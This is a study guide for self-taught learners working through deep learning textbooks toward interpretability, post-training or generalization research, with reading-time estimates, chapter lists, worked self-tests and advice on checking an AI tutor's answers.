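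Self-taught readers have good reason to read the shared foundations in order and consult the rest. In Prince's book, the foundations are chapters 2 to 9, which explain how to build, train and test a network. They fill 144 pages, about a quarter of the book, and nearly everything later depends on them. After that, someone learning interpretability can go to transformers, and someone working on post-training can add reinforcement learning. Graph networks can wait until a project needs them. Readers who plan to work on theory have more reason to continue in order.

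No experiment seems to have followed people over several months as they either read a technical book cover to cover or consulted it as needed, so this recommendation is a judgment based on indirect evidence. A learner who has started three textbooks and finished none has more direct evidence about themselves, and should probably begin with a project and consult the book while working on it.

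## Planning the reading and testing what was learned

Reading an entire textbook before starting research delays the first experiment by months. Choosing a research task first limits the reading to what the task requires. Self-learners also have no exam, so they need another way to check whether they learned the material.

### From a research task to a reading list

The procedure has six steps, and the last three repeat throughout a project.

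1. **Name the research task.** "Learn interpretability" rules out no chapters. "Train a linear probe to tell whether GPT-2 Small is reading a true sentence or a false one" rules out most of them.
2. **Test the prerequisites**, using the four questions below.
3. **Choose chapters.** The probe requires logistic regression, the residual stream and a separate test set.
4. **Read with exercises.** After each section, close the book and write down the main idea from memory, since recall makes learning last.
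5. **Use the idea in code**, ideally within a day or two.
6. **Return to the book when stuck**, with a written question.

For the coding step, Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) recommends building from simple to complex and predicting the result of each stage before testing it. Suppose the learner trains the probe on 200 sentences. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 numbers per token, so the probe has more weights than examples and can probably fit any labels, even random ones. A good first experiment is therefore to shuffle the labels and predict a score of about 50% on new sentences. A much higher score would suggest that test sentences have leaked into the training set.

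If, with the true labels, the probe then gets 100% on its training sentences but 55% on new ones, the learner can return to the book with a precise question about how to reduce overfitting with so few examples. Sections 8.3 and 9.1 of Prince address it. When code runs but the results make no sense, the five pages on debugging in section 11.5 of Goodfellow and colleagues are still helpful. Neel Nanda also has a useful rule for exploring, which is to try another approach after two hours of learning nothing.

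The prerequisite test should take about 20 minutes:

- Multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) by the column (4, 1). The answer is (6, 3).
- Find the slope of (3w − 1)² at w = 1. The answer is 12.
- One message in 100 is harmful. A filter flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. What share of flagged messages are harmful? The answer is about 15%.
- Write a Python function that finds the position of the largest number in a list, without using a built-in function for it.

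Passing requires getting all four right. Prince's background notebook and appendix B help with the first two, and appendix C helps with the third. Someone who can't start the fourth should learn some Python before reading any of the three books.

### How long the reading takes

Six pages an hour is a reasonable assumption. Champlain College's *Course Workload Considerations* reproduces a table of reading rates from Rice University. For dense textbook pages of 750 words, the table gives seven pages an hour if some concepts are new and five if many are. These rates are for "engaged reading", which Minnesota State's *Course Load Estimation* describes as reading while also working on problems and drawing inferences. Rutgers University's *Course Workload Estimator* says they probably understate the time. The underlying research is on ordinary prose, and a page of derivations can easily take 20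 minutes, so the table below also gives totals for three pages an hour.

The last two columns add three hours of exercises and coding for every chapter after the introduction. Readers of the Goodfellow book would have to find those exercises elsewhere.

| | Pages | Hours at 6 pages an hour | Hours at 3 pages an hour | At 6, with exercises | At 3, with exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow book | 710 | 118 | 237 | 175 | 294 |
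| Bishop book | 608 | 101 | 203 | 158 | 260 |
| Prince book | 435 | 73 | 145 | 133 | 205 |
| Prince, chapters 2–9, 11 and 12 | 198 | 33 | 66 | 63 | 96 |

The ten chapters in the last row cover the foundations, residual networks and transformers. At five hours a week, they take about seven weeks by the most optimistic estimate and about 19 weeks (96 hours) by the least optimistic. To fit 96 hours into the one month that Nanda allows for basics, a learner would need to study 24 hours a week.

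Measuring your own speed is better than trusting either rate. Pages 96–107 of Prince, on backpropagation, are a fair sample because they mix text and equations. If those 12 pages take you three hours, you read four pages an hour and will need about 50 hours for the ten chapters, before exercises. The page counts include notes and problems, which fill five of the backpropagation chapter's 22 pages, so you will finish sooner if you skip the notes.

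### Chapter lists for three aims

All three lists are for readers who have read chapters 2 to 9 of Prince, which take 24 hours at six pages an hour. Each list adds 50 to 60 pages, or eight to ten hours.

For the interpretability of language models:

| Sections | Reason |
|---|---|
| Prince 11.2–11.4 | Residual connections create the residual stream, and normalization rescales it |
| Prince 12.1–12.7 | These sections cover tokens, attention, masks and GPT models |
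| Bishop 12.1.3–12.1.7 | The derivation shows why queries and keys need separate matrices |
| Bishop 5.4.3 | Most linear probes are logistic regressions |
| Goodfellow 2.7–2.8 | Researchers use eigenvalues and singular values to describe what an attention head does |
| Goodfellow 13.4 and 14.2 | Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders look for meaningful directions in activations |

Nanda lists four techniques that a newcomer should be able to code on GPT-2 Small: linear probing, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder, finding the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and *activation patching*. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. None of the three textbooks teaches it, so ARENA's notebooks are the natural next step.

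For post-training research:

| Sections | Reason |
|---|---|
| Prince 12.1–12.7 | The policy is a transformer that chooses the next token |
| Bishop 12.3.5 | It explains how pre-training leads to fine-tuning, and covers LoRA |
| Prince C.5 | KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model from its reference |
| Prince 19.1–19.2 | Papers assume the vocabulary of states, rewards and returns |
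| Prince 19.5–19.6 | PPO and GRPO are policy gradient methods |
| Prince 21.1 | It gives names to the ways a reward can differ from what people want |

Lambert's book should come straight after this list.

For the theory of generalization:

| Sections | Reason |
|---|---|
| Goodfellow 5.2–5.4 | This is the fullest classical account of capacity, bias and variance |
| Bishop 4.3 | It derives the split of the error into bias, variance and noise |
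| Bishop 9.1 | The "no free lunch" theorem shows why every theory of generalization needs assumptions |
| Goodfellow 7.8 | In a simple case, stopping training early acts much like an L2 penalty |
| Prince 20.1–20.5 | These sections test popular explanations against experiments |

Future theorists should do more exercises than the other two groups. The published solutions to the Bishop book cover both chapters in this list.

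### Three tests with pass marks

**Derive the gradient of the softmax cross-entropy loss.** This is the loss that language models train on. The task is to find how it changes with each score z that goes into the softmax, starting from a blank page. If c is the correct token and p is the list of probabilities, then

loss = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln(sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k)

Raising the score z_j changes the second term at the rate exp(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j. If j is the correct token, the first term contributes −1. The gradient is therefore

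p_j − y_j

where y_j is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. For scores of 0, ln 2 and ln 5, the probabilities are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. If the second token is correct, the gradient is (1/8, −6/8, 5/8).

To pass, a learner should finish the derivation in 15 minutes without notes, then check it with numbers. The gradient's entries must add up to zero, and raising the second score by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.0075. The second check takes a minute on a calculator.

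Learners who get stuck can first try Prince's problems 7.4 and 7.5, which cover the squared error and the two-class loss. His website has no answers to these two, but slides from Stanford CS231n, a course on deep learning for computer vision, derive the two-class gradient step by step. The slides also include a quick check for any network: the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix must have the same shape as the matrix.

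One useful test is to **write causal attention without help**, starting from an empty file, with an hour to finish and no AI assistant or code to copy. The function should take a table of token vectors and return one output per token. To check it, the reader can change the token at each position in turn and rerun the function. Outputs before the changed token must stay the same, to within about 0.000001, and outputs from that token onwards should change. The second condition matters because a function that ignored its input would pass the first.

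Backpropagation gives a stricter version of the test. The reader adds up the entries of the output at one position and computes the gradient of that sum with respect to every input token. The gradient must be exactly zero for all later tokens. With four tokens there are 16 pairs of output and input, and the gradient must be zero for six of them.

The test is also worth running on a complete transformer, with dropout turned off because it makes outputs random. A falling training loss can't replace the test. Karpathy describes a common bug that mixes information between the examples in a batch, and says a network with this bug will typically still train well enough. Once the code passes, it is worth comparing with a published version, such as the one in *Notes on implementing attention* or Raschka's PyTorch walkthrough.

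**Explain a double descent plot.** Prince's figure 8.10 is a good choice because it shows the same experiment with correct labels and with 15% of them randomized. Cover the caption and the first panel, and explain the second panel aloud in five minutes. A passing explanation makes four points:

- The test error peaks near the size at which the network can just fit all its training data.
- A network of that size has to bend sharply to pass through the wrong labels.
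- A larger network has many exact fits available, and some of them are smoother.
- Nothing in the loss requires a smooth fit, so the second descent needs a further explanation, which is still uncertain.

People most often confuse the third and fourth points. Finally, the reader can predict what the covered panel looks like. Its test error keeps falling with no peak, so anyone who predicted a peak has learned the shape of the curve but not the reason for it.

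### Signs that the plan is failing

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Three finished chapters and no exercises | Do two problems from each chapter before reading further |
| Looking up the same idea for the third time | Write half a page on it with a small numerical example, then redo the example from memory the next day |
| Every line makes sense, but the problems are impossible to start | Rework one of the book's examples with different numbers |
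| The code works, but you can't explain one of its lines | Delete the function and write it again without help |
| An hour on a single page | Read another book's explanation, using the page tables in the earlier sections |
| A month of reading and no experiment | Start a one-day project with what you already know |
| A new reading plan every week | Finish a weekend project before reading any more advice |

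The last sign is easy to mistake for diligence. In the comments on Nanda's guide, a recent graduate describes following links from one article to the next, each recommending something different, and getting much less done as a result. Nanda calls this a common trap. He thinks most people would learn more about whether the work suits them from a weekend project than from further reading.

### Using an AI tutor with the book open

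An AI tutor can hurt students' performance even when it has the right course materials. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The tutor, based on GPT-4o, drew on materials that instructors had chosen for their own courses. Access to it lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. The size of the effect is uncertain because the trial had only 30 instructors, but there is no sign of a benefit.

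The students' requests suggest a reason. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts this trial with one in which a little AI-powered maths practice may have helped struggling middle schoolers. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) likewise found more promise in tutors that reason step by step than in ones that give answers.

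A self-learner can ask a language model mostly for feedback. For the softmax derivation, they can give the model their attempt and pages 67–69 of Prince, and ask it to point out the first wrong line without correcting it. The pages also show the model which notation to use.

The answers still need checking, and the cheapest method depends on the kind of claim:

- **What the book says.** Ask for the page or equation number, and look it up.
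- **A formula.** Put in small numbers. If the tutor gives the softmax gradient as y − p, raising the correct token's score should increase the loss, and a calculator shows that it doesn't.
- **Code.** Run a test that you wrote before seeing the answer.

Nanda recommends getting two answers and comparing them. If they contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models can share a mistake.

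They can also use an error from the book, such as Prince's description of layer normalization on page 216. A learner who implements the book's version and then changes the last token will see the earlier outputs change too.
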